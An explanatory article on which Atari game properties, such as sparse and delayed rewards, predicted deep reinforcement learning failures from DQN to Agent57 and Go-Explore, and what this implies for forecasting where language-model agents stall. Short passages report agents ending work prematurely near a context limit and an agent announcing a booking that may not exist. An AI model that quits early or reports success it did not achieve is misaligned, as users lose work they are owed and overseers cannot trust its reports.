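# Which game properties predicted deep reinforcement learning failure, and what they say about where AI agents will stall

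## What is a stall, and what does it take to predict one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network, which is a large adjustable mathematical function, chooses the agent's actions. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers tested deep RL mainly on video games. Agents passed human scores on most of the Atari console games but got almost nowhere on a few. Researchers explained the failures by properties of the games, such as rare rewards or dangers that show up late. Agents built on language models, which now write software and answer customers' requests, also succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and people explain their failures in much the same way. If the game properties did predict failure, comparable properties of real tasks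 might help a forecaster judge where the newer agents will get stuck.

### A game with two buttons

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a game called deep sea. The player starts in the top left corner of a square grid, say ten rows by ten columns, and drops one row per step. At each step it presses one of two buttons, which move it left or right. Which button moves it right differs from square to square but never changes between plays. The player loses a thousandth of a point each time it moves right. If it moves right at all ten steps, it gets one point at the end. Otherwise, it gets no points at the end.

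At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the square it is on) and picks an action (a button). It then gets a reward, which may be zero or negative, and the next observation. An episode is one play from start to finish. Its horizon is the number of steps, and its return is the sum of the rewards. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, such as "press either button at random" or "always move right". Learning means changing the policy to increase the return.

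The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect after taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. The same action can therefore have different Q-values under different policies. In the ten-row game, moving right on the first step has a Q-value of 0.99 if the policy keeps moving right, because the player earns one point for the prize minus ten small penalties. If the policy moves randomly after the first step, the Q-value is slightly below zero, because the player has only one chance in 512 of reaching the prize and is still penalized for about half of its remaining moves. The deep Q-network (DQN), the agent behind the early Atari results, learns estimates of Q-values and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

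Agents often also discount future rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes multiplying a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a one-point reward is worth 0.39 points at the start if it arrives at the end of ten steps, and 0.00003 points if it arrives at the end of a hundred. Discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end, but a low γ makes the agent short-sighted.

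A typical deep RL agent starts without knowing the rules of a game, or what a ladder or a key is for. It has to learn everything from the rewards, which takes a great deal of play. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calculated that Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to bring its median score over 57 Atari games up to the human level. Most people learn to play one of these games in a few minutes.

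A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It reads a task, issues a command, such as one to run a test or search a file, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is called the scaffold, or harness, and it affects how well the agent does. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) could predict how well a new pairing of model and scaffold would do on coding tasks by adding a score for the model to a score for the scaffold.

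The main difference between the two kinds of agent is that a deep RL agent learns one game from nothing over millions of steps, while a language model starts with knowledge from its training, which may itself have included reinforcement learning. The language model usually gets one attempt, during which its network does not change. So a deep RL agent has failed when its policy still scores badly after long training, and a language-model agent has failed when a single run ends without reaching the goal. A game property that severely hinders learning might have no effect on a run in which no learning takes place.

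### Stalls, failures and plateaus

A stall is a run that stops making progress before reaching its goal, because the agent loops, drifts, gives up or submits too early. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would wrap up its work prematurely as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in at once. In an ordinary failure, the agent works through to the end but gets the task wrong.

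How common each type of failure is depends on the model. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in many languages, sorts every failed run into one of five categories. The largest category is wrong output for the stronger models and reaching the step limit for the smallest ones, with the step limit accounting for up to 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B. A property that predicts failure for a strong model may therefore have little to do with stalling, though a run classed as "wrong output" can also be one where the agent stopped too soon.

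An agent's own account of its run can't establish whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may announce a reservation, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service tasks that were also scored by the final state of a database. They replayed failed runs to look for an irreversible mistake, meaning an action after which the goal was out of reach, and could confirm one in only 66 of 596 failures. Most of the rest were stalls, in which the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by handing the customer to a human.

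A stall is a period in which successive models fail to improve on a class of tasks, so a single run cannot show one. A property can predict failure very well without predicting a stall. METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" thought to make real work harder than benchmark work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), each extra point of messiness went with a success rate roughly 8% lower than the task's length would suggest. Yet on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Messiness predicted which tasks agents were more likely to fail at any given time, but not where progress would stop.

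### The properties, one at a time

Reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step, so most attempts give the learner no signal. A player pressing buttons at random wins the prize in the ten-row deep sea game once in 1,024 plays on average, and in the fifty-row game about once in a million billion.

Reward is delayed when it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it, whether or not it is rare. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Space Invaders, where a shot at the mothership scores long after the player fires.

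Danger is delayed when harm appears many steps after the action that caused it, often too late to undo. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "dead-ends" for the states between the action and the harm. In the paper's toy game, a player can keep choosing moves for some time after its death has become certain.

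A task is partially observable when the agent's current observation does not contain everything it needs to choose well. In one of Osband and colleagues' tests, the agent sees a cue only at the first step and earns a reward for acting on it at the last step.

A long horizon just means many steps in the episode or task. With two buttons, each added step doubles the number of possible plays.

In practice these tend to turn up together, but nothing forces them to. Take an easy version of the grid game, in which every move to the right drops a coin at once and the player can see all it needs. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, start from much the same game and then hold the coins back until the end. Other single changes bring in the other properties:

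| Change to the coin game | Property it adds | What stays easy |
|---|---|---|
| A single step with a thousand buttons, one of which pays | Sparse reward | The coin drops at once |
| All coins paid out after the last row | Delayed reward | Every play yields a count of good moves |
| A left turn in row two leads to a pit in row nine, whatever the player does in between | Delayed danger | Good moves still pay at once |
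| The correct button for the last row flashes once, in row one | Partial observability | The game is short and the coins plentiful |
| Ten thousand rows | Long horizon | Every good move still pays at once |

Real agents also fail on different tasks, so it makes little sense to call a game hard without saying for which agent. On the cue test, Osband and colleagues found that DQN learned nothing once it had to remember the cue for more than one step. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to 30 steps, the length of the stretches used to train it, and no better than chance beyond that. On deep sea, the recurrent agent did badly, and only a variant of DQN designed for exploration scored well.

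One property can also introduce another. When Rajan and colleagues delayed the rewards in small artificial environments, every algorithm they tried got worse. They attributed this to partial observability, because the current state no longer showed the earlier actions that had earned the reward. A game that seems hard because of delayed rewards may therefore be hard because the agent lacks memory.

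### What counts as a prediction

A game property predicts failure only if someone fixed its definition before knowing the result. The property must also work on tasks that weren't used to choose it, and it must predict better than a simple baseline, a crude rule that anyone could apply without a theory. Noticing that rewards are rare in a game an agent has already failed describes that failure, but doesn't show that rare rewards predict failure.

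Researchers usually score such predictions with one of two numbers. The first, rank correlation, compares the order of the tasks by predicted difficulty with their order by actual difficulty. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If four games come out in the predicted order except that the middle two are swapped, the usual version (Spearman's) is 0.8.

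The other number, AUROC, suits pass-or-fail outcomes. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure as harder than a random success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose an agent failed three tasks, which the predictor had given difficulty scores of 9, 7 and 4, and solved two, with scores of 5 and 2. Of the six pairs of one failure and one success, the predictor ranked five correctly and one incorrectly (it put the failed 4 below the solved 5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

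Laidlaw and colleagues used both numbers to test predictors on 155 game environments. One predictor was a classic worst-case formula, which uses only the number of actions and the number of steps to calculate how much play the hardest possible game of that size would require. Its rank correlation with the amount of play that PPO, a popular deep RL algorithm, actually needed was 0.24. Its AUROC for whether PPO would succeed at all was 0.57, barely better than guessing. A long horizon by itself was a poor predictor.

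Both numbers measure only how well a predictor ranks tasks. A predictor can rank every task correctly and still estimate a 90% chance of success where the true chance is 40%, which is a serious flaw for anyone who plans to act on the estimate.

The coding study by Ge and colleagues is an example of a prediction that passes. They described each task by features such as its problem statement, its tests and the state of the code, fitted a model on some of the tasks and predicted which agents would solve the others. Their baseline predicted each agent's average success rate on every task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the model reached an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.718 for the baseline. In a harder test, they fitted the model on three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth. The best version still beat the baseline, with 0.696 against 0.571 on one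 benchmark and 0.743 against 0.637 on another, but it was a much weaker predictor. The features also included the reference solution, which isn't available when forecasting real work that nobody has done yet. With the problem statement alone, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786.

Crude baselines can be strong. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, the number of steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716. A rule that always named the last step as the one where a failed run went wrong was right 67% to 96% of the time across their data. They therefore report how far a method beats the best such rule, which they choose on one random half of the runs and score on the other half so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate its score. A baseline's performance can also vary between domains. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456,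 slightly worse than guessing, on retail tasks.

A predictor can have a high AUROC without being able to tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, consider two tasks from the Django software project, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once, so the 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes. If a predictor scores every run by its task's failure rate, it ranks 81 of the 100 failure-success pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the other 18, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

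The same arithmetic applies to sparse reward, messiness or any other fixed property of a task. Such a property has the same value on every attempt, so it can help predict which tasks an agent will tend to fail, but not which attempts at a given task will fail.

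## Which Atari games defeated deep reinforcement learning?

Most evidence on where deep RL failed comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets a learning agent play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the games make a good test because they vary widely, people find them challenging, and outside companies wrote them, so no researcher could tailor them to an algorithm.

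The agent receives the screen image, which changes 60 times a second, and chooses a joystick direction and whether to press the button. Its reward is the change in the score. An episode usually ends when the player loses its last life. Researchers normally keep an algorithm's settings the same for every game, but an agent that "plays 49 games" is 49 separate networks that each play one game.

Raw scores don't compare across games. A perfect game of Pong is worth 21 points, while DQN scored 85,950 in Atlantis. Researchers therefore convert them to human-normalised scores, using a formula that appears in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about DQN:

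100 × (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A random player gets 0% and the human, a professional games tester, gets 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the raw scores. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the random player scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat the random player by 399.5 points and the tester did so by 30.1, so DQN's normalised score is 1,327%. When the tester was hardly better than random, a small change in score changes the percentage a lot. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the gap was only 3.1 points, so one extra point adds 32 percentage points.

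### The games DQN could not play

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues reported in *Nature* how DQN performed on 49 Atari games after training on 200 million frames of each, or about 39 days of continuous play. They defined human level as 75% of a human tester's score. DQN reached that level on 29 games and matched or beat the tester on 23 of them. Its lowest scores relative to the tester's were on Montezuma's Revenge (0%), Private Eye (3%), Gravitar (5%) and Frostbite (6%).

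The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps. Just to leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. DQN never scored a point. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the long-term planning that such games require. Montezuma's Revenge does require it, but this explanation doesn't distinguish a rare reward from a late one, or either from a long game. It also does little to explain why DQN managed only 7% on Asteroids, a shooting game with frequent points.

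### Sorting the games by exploration

A year later, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They called a game easy if an agent like DQN can find a high-scoring policy with no more exploration than an occasional random button press. They called the rest hard and divided them by how often rewards come. Ten hard games have dense rewards: Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert, Surround, Wizard of Wor and Zaxxon. Seven have sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

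Fourteen of these 17 games were among the 49 that DQN had played. DQN missed the 75% mark on 11 of the 14, and on 9 of the 35 easy games. The "hard" label predicts DQN's failures with an AUROC of 0.72, which is useful but far from perfect. Sparse reward alone scores only 0.58, because five of the 49 games had it and DQN failed on 20. But sparse reward did predict the very worst results. The table shows DQN's ten lowest scores, along with those of Double DQN, a slightly later version.

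| Game | Exploration group | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Hard, sparse reward | 0% | 0% |
| Private Eye | Hard, sparse reward | 3% | 1% |
| Gravitar | Hard, sparse reward | 5% | 0% |
| Frostbite | Hard, dense reward | 6% | 4% |
| Asteroids | Easy | 7% | 2% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Hard, dense reward | 13% | 19% |
| Bowling | Easy | 15% | 36% |
| Double Dunk | Easy | 17% | 397% |
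| Seaquest | Easy | 26% | 39% |
| Venture | Hard, sparse reward | 32% | 8% |

Four of the ten games are easy to explore, so something other than exploration must have held DQN back. One cause was that DQN takes the highest of several noisy Q-value estimates, which tends to be an overestimate. Double DQN reduces this error by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another. It raised the number of games at human level from 29 to 34, with six games reaching that level and one, Ice Hockey, falling below it. Three of the six were easy to explore (Asterix, Double Dunk and River Raid). The other three (Bank Heist, Wizard of Wor and Zaxxon) were considered hard to explore, yet they improved with a fix that had nothing to do with exploration. None of the sparse-reward games that DQN had failed reached human level with Double DQN.

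DQN had already done fairly well on three of the hard games. It scored 77% on H.E.R.O. and 78% on Qbert, just above the threshold, and 102% on Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The player earns nothing in Freeway until the chicken reaches the far side, but pressing "up" repeatedly can get it there. In one of Bellemare and colleagues' tests, a policy that alternated between waiting and pressing only "up" reached the top of the screen 1,285 times. Sparse rewards can be easy to find if very simple behavior leads to them.

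In the same paper, an agent called A3C scored zero even on Freeway, and also on Enduro, a racing game in the easy group. DQN averaged 31 points on Freeway and 348 on Enduro. When Bellemare and colleagues gave A3C a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, it scored 27 on Freeway and 749 on Enduro. So Enduro could be an exploration problem for A3C but not for DQN.

### From Rainbow to Agent57

Over the next few years, average scores rose much faster than the lowest ones. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN, including the double-network one, into a single agent. After only 7 million frames, the agent's median score over 57 games matched DQN's best. But a median can rise without any progress on the worst games, and Hessel and colleagues named Montezuma's Revenge as a game where occasional random button presses are a poor way to explore.

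By 2019, two agents were beating the human score on nearly every game. R2D2, which has a recurrent network and gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, did so on 52 of the 57. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, did so on 51. MuZero's median score was nearly 24 times the human's, but on Venture it did no better than random play.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep RL agent to beat the human score on all 57 games. The agent, built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combines R2D2 with a bonus for novelty and a controller that adjusts how much it explores and how far ahead it values rewards. The table gives human-normalised scores for the six games on which MuZero had failed. The middle column is for a version of R2D2 that could adjust how far ahead it valued rewards but had no novelty bonus.

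| Game | Group in 2016 | MuZero | R2D2 with adjustable discount | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Hard, sparse | 0% | 63% | 197% |
| Pitfall | Hard, sparse | 3% | 3% | 284% |
| Private Eye | Hard, sparse | 22% | 58% | 115% |
| Venture | Hard, sparse | 0% | 190% | 221% |
| Solaris | Hard, sparse | −11% | 596% | 387% |
| Skiing | Easy | −101% | 104% | 101% |

In DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Agent57*, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) named four games on which every earlier deep RL agent had failed. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall have sparse rewards, so an agent must explore extensively before it receives any. In Solaris and Skiing, the difficulty is the long delay between an action and its consequences. In Skiing, for example, the player is penalized for a missed gate only at the bottom of the slope. MuZero did worse than random play on both Solaris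 and Skiing.

Agents before Agent57 had already beaten the human score on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In 2016, one run of Bellemare and colleagues' agent with a novelty bonus reached 6,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human score of 4,753 that Agent57 had to beat. Never Give Up, which DeepMind later developed into Agent57, beat the human on Pitfall. But no single agent before Agent57 had beaten the human on all the games with one set of settings, and gains on some games came at the expense of others. Never Give Up beat the human on 51 games, no more than MuZero, and played about as badly as a random player on Surround, where R2D2 had a perfect score.

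Comparing these agents gives the best evidence that sparse and delayed reward were separate obstacles. R2D2 with an adjustable discount outscored the human on Skiing and Solaris but not on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Private Eye. Never Give Up, which adds a novelty bonus, outscored the human on Pitfall but not on Skiing or Solaris. If all these games had been hard for the same reason, the same change should have helped on all of them.

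Agent57 also played far more than its predecessors. It passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames and on the last one, Skiing, after 78 billion. That is about 41 years of continuous play, or 390 times what DQN had. With less training, it would have failed on many games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports Agent57's scores after 1 billion frames, when it was still below the human score on nine of the first twelve games in alphabetical order, from Alien to Boxing. It passed the human score on all nine with more training. The paper's own agent, MEME, was above the human score on all twelve after 200 million frames.

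### Disputes over the yardstick

An agent can beat the tester and still play worse than the best people. Toromanoff and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and argued that researchers should compare agents with human world records instead. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the standard human scores may underestimate what people can do, and that agents were still far from the best possible score on some games. On Skiing, the tester scored −4,337, Agent57 −4,203 and a perfect run −3,272. If the perfect run counted as 100%, Agent57 would get 93%. Agent57's lead over the tester on Private Eye was also small compared with the variation between its runs. If the tester had been somewhat better, Agent57 would have failed on both games.

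Researchers have used different human scores. The tester's score for Asteroids is 13,157 in the tables with the DQN results and 47,389 in the Agent57 paper. Replacing the older human scores with the newer ones moves five of DQN's 49 games across the 75% threshold. Beam Rider, Enduro, H.E.R.O. and Up and Down drop below it, while Chopper Command rises above it. The comparison is rough because DQN's scores come from games cut off after five minutes. All five games were in the middle of DQN's range, and its five lowest games are Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Asteroids with either set of human scores.

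A second objection is that the original Arcade Learning Environment is deterministic. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so every game starts in the same state, and the same button presses always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of presses, without learning to respond to what is on the screen. Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", where each frame has some chance, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using its new one, so a memorised sequence soon stops working.

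DQN's results depended a good deal on familiar openings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* also reports a test in which each game began at a point taken from a human expert's play and ran for up to 30 minutes. DQN reached 75% of the human score on only 19 games, down from 29. Its score on Asterix fell from 70% of the human score to slightly below that of random play. The longer games may account for part of the drop.

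DQN failed on its worst games with or without random repeats of its previous action. Bellemare and colleagues trained it both ways. On Breakout, it averaged 86 points with the repeats and 259 without them, although the two set-ups also differed in whether losing a life ended a training episode. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored practically nothing either way, and on Private Eye it stayed below 100 points, while the human player scored almost 70,000. Random repeats disrupt memorised sequences of actions, so they make little difference to an agent that never finds a reward and has no good sequence to memorise.

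The objection matters more for Agent57, because DeepMind ran it without sticky actions. All 57 of its wins came on the predictable version of the games, though each game began with a random delay. Later work has often used sticky actions but made the games easier in another way. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that most researchers who use sticky actions still tell the agent which buttons do anything in each game. That paper tested four relatives of DQN with both sticky actions and the full set of buttons. On Amidar, one of the hard games with dense rewards, the best of the four averaged 922 points after 50 million steps, a little over half the human score. Amidar was no longer a challenge for the best agents overall, but simpler ones were still failing at it ten years after DQN.

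The most serious objection is that a high score may not mean the agent has learned the game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) simplified Atari games by altering their memory as they ran. In the simplified versions, the cars in Freeway stand still, Kangaroo has no monkeys or falling coconuts, and the opponent in Pong stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. They tested agents trained only on the original games and compared them with more than a hundred people who had practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes.

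People scored higher on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the standard deep RL agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. In Pong, agents had learned to judge where the ball was from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it, so they lost this cue when the opponent stood still. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could keep learning while they played the altered version and the agents could not. IMPALA's original scores were also so high that its average stayed above the human level. Delfosse and colleagues didn't test Agent57.

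DQN had played Pong, Freeway and Kangaroo at human level in 2015. Agents failed on the simplified versions because the game they had practised differed from the one they then had to play. This mismatch depends as much on how researchers train and test an agent as on the game itself. Sparse or delayed rewards don't explain the failures, since rewards were often easier to reach in the simplified versions.

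### Predictions or explanations?

The labels explained DQN's results after the fact. Mnih and colleagues already had the results when they offered theirs. Bellemare and colleagues grouped the games a year later, and they came close to defining a hard game as one where DQN's way of exploring doesn't work.

The grouping was in print before anyone built the later agents, so for them it was a prediction. The sparse-reward label predicted MuZero's failures well, with an AUROC of 0.90. MuZero failed on five of the seven sparse-reward games and on only one of the other 50. The broader "hard" label did less well, at 0.80, because MuZero beat the human on all ten of the hard games with dense rewards. DQN had played nine of those ten and failed on seven. Within three years, "hard to explore" no longer predicted failure unless the rewards were also sparse.

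Without any theory, a forecaster could have used DQN's 2015 scores to predict MuZero's failures almost as well as the sparse label does. Of the 49 games that DQN had played, MuZero failed on three: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Ranking the games from worst to best by DQN's score gives an AUROC of 0.95 for these failures, compared with 0.98 for the sparse label. With only three failures to predict, that difference means very little.

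Researchers also changed their explanations to fit the results. In 2016 they grouped Skiing with the easy games, but it was the last game Agent57 mastered. They classed Solaris as a sparse-reward game in 2016, but by 2020 they attributed its difficulty to delay. The results of R2D2 and Never Give Up support the later explanation, but nobody had used delay to single out Skiing and Solaris before agents failed on them.

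All these tests also reuse the same few dozen games. Researchers had seen agents struggle with Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Solaris before Bellemare and colleagues sorted the games.

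## Why do sparse rewards stop learning?

A deep RL agent improves by comparing the rewards from different actions and favoring the actions that bring more. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) explains that if every attempt scores zero, all actions look equally good, so the agent might as well choose at random. But random play has already failed to find a reward, so the agent stays stuck.

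DQN explores by occasionally pressing random buttons, a method called ε-greedy, but this doesn't break this loop. Before the first reward, the Q-value estimates that guide its other moves come from the network's arbitrary starting values.

### The arithmetic of random search

Suppose a game has two buttons and pays one point for a single correct sequence of 20 presses. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so a random attempt succeeds about once in a million. An attempt with 19 correct presses scores zero, just like one that goes wrong on the first press, so the agent gets no better with practice. After 1,048,576 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that it has never received the reward.

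If the game also gives a reward after the tenth correct press, a random attempt reaches that reward once in 1,024 tries. Once the agent has learned those ten presses, it needs about another 1,024 attempts to find the other ten, for a total of about two thousand instead of a million. With a reward after every fifth press, the agent would need four searches of 32 attempts, or 128 in total. All three versions of the game are 20 presses long, so the difficulty comes from the gap between rewards rather than the game's length. This idea is related to the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of difficulty.

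These figures assume the agent can repeat what it has learned without mistakes. If it presses the wrong button 5% of the time, it gets through ten known presses in 60% of attempts, and the second search takes about 1,700 attempts instead of 1,024. It would get through a known route of 100 presses only 0.6% of the time. The random presses an agent needs to find new places also keep it from reaching the end of the route it knows.

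The figures also assume that only one sequence works. In most games, more than one does. In Freeway, for example, an agent can earn points simply by pressing "up".

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player's character, Panama Joe, starts near the top of a room with two locked doors. He earns the first reward by picking up a key on the left, past a rolling skull, and has to carry it back the way he came to unlock either door. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that rewards in this game are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

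On the way to the key, Joe has to walk towards the skull and jump over it at the right moment, and he loses a life if he makes a small error. An agent pressing random buttons therefore has to find the way to the key and also survive long enough to reach it.

Sparse rewards don't always stop learning, though. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, trained Rainbow with only ε-greedy exploration. Its average score was 0.5 points after 10 million frames, 553 after 50 million, and 780 after both 100 million and 200 million. DQN had scored zero with the same amount of play. One possible reason for the difference is that Rainbow replays the most informative of its stored experiences more often, so it can learn more from a rare lucky reward. If so, DQN scored zero partly because it failed to learn from rewards, and not only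 because it failed to find them.

### Paying the agent to find new screens

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for novelty on top of the game's own rewards. The obvious method is to count how often the agent has seen each screen and shrink the bonus as the count grows. In Atari games this count is nearly always zero, because the exact same screen rarely appears twice.

Bellemare and colleagues solved this with "pseudo-counts". They used a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far, and updates after every new one. A big update means that the screen was unfamiliar. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before the update and ρ′ after it, the pseudo-count is:

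ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Real screens have tiny probabilities, so this example uses larger ones to make the formula easier to follow. If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 25% to 40%, its pseudo-count is 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 1, as if the agent had seen it once before. If the probability rises only to 26%, the pseudo-count is 18.5. The bonus was 0.05 / √(pseudo-count + 0.01), so a completely new screen earned 0.5 points and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005.

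With this bonus, the agent regularly got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. A3C did little or no better than random play on 15 of 60 games, and adding the bonus reduced that number to 10.

However, the agent had relied on dying to get out of the first room. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roderick, Grimm and Tellex gave a pseudo-count agent one life per game instead of the usual six. With six lives, the agent learned to pick up the key and then die, because the game puts Joe back at the start with the key still in his hand. With one life, it had to walk back, and it never left the room. The key is so small that the screens on the way back look almost the same as those on the way out, so the agent earned little or no bonus for returning. Rewards were equally sparse in both versions, but the one-life version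 required the agent to retrace its steps, which this particular bonus discouraged.

Burda and colleagues measured novelty with two neural networks, a method they called random network distillation (RND). The first network has fixed random settings and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. Its error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

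In one test, Burda and colleagues hid the game's rewards from the agent and trained it on the bonus alone. It still consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run it found 21. It picked up keys because they opened doors to new rooms. So the agent could learn the jumping and climbing that the early rooms require, but had lacked a signal to learn them from. When they combined the bonus with the game's rewards, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

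They also found that it mattered how the agent treated death. If the bonuses end when the game does, an agent that dies loses all the novelty it could have found later, so it may learn to avoid risks such as the skull. An agent trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when its expected bonuses carried on into the next game.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that a bonus of this kind eventually disappears, because the second network learns to predict so well. DeepMind's Never Give Up agent addresses this by multiplying the RND bonus by another that is large when the current screen differs from those earlier in the same episode. This second bonus resets every episode, so the agent still has a reason to travel through rooms it has visited many times before. The comparison uses a learned description of the screen that focuses on things the agent can control.

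### Returning before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributed the failures to two other faults. In "detachment", an agent loses track of promising places. Once it has used up the bonus along a route, there may be nothing to lead it back to the end of that route. In "derailment", random actions throw the agent off course before it gets back to the edge of what it knows, as in the button arithmetic.

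Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image, so that similar screens count as one place. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring those it has explored from less often.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the route to each.

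This produces good routes, but each is a fixed sequence of button presses that a single sticky action could ruin. Go-Explore therefore uses a second phase to train a neural network to play from these recordings, with sticky actions switched on.

Go-Explore explores with random actions, much like the agents that failed. Those actions were good enough when they started from the edge of the known territory instead of the beginning of the game. Loading saved games wasn't enough on its own. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, reports that standard planning algorithms, which try out moves in a simulator, score zero on Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many situations to search.

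The next table compares the methods' scores. None of them learned from human play, although some earlier agents did. "Resets" means loading saved games during exploration. "Game knowledge" means researchers chose which features the method tracks, such as Joe's room, position and keys.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | |
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (best run) | No points | None |
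| RND | About 11,000 | No points | None |
| Never Give Up | About 11,000 | Above human | None |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 | Resets |
| Go-Explore | 97,728 | 20,093 | Game knowledge |
| Go-Explore | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Resets and game knowledge |

The Montezuma's Revenge scores for RND and Never Give Up come from Catacora Ocana and colleagues, and the Pitfall results for pseudo-counts and RND come from Ali Taïga and colleagues. Never Give Up scored on Pitfall only without sticky actions, so its result isn't directly comparable with Go-Explore's. In the version of Go-Explore without resets, a neural network learned to walk back to places in the archive. That version's scores show that the method doesn't depend on loading saved games, but the version did have game knowledge. With resets, game knowledge raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold.

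### Do the bonuses help on other games?

Researchers had usually tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. They had also used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues added four bonuses to the same Rainbow agent: RND, two kinds of pseudo-count, and a "curiosity" bonus for situations where the agent is bad at predicting the result of its action. They trained each version on 60 games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions.

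The table gives average scores for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard to explore and having sparse rewards. The pseudo-count column is for the 2016 version, and the human scores come from Ecoffet and colleagues' paper.

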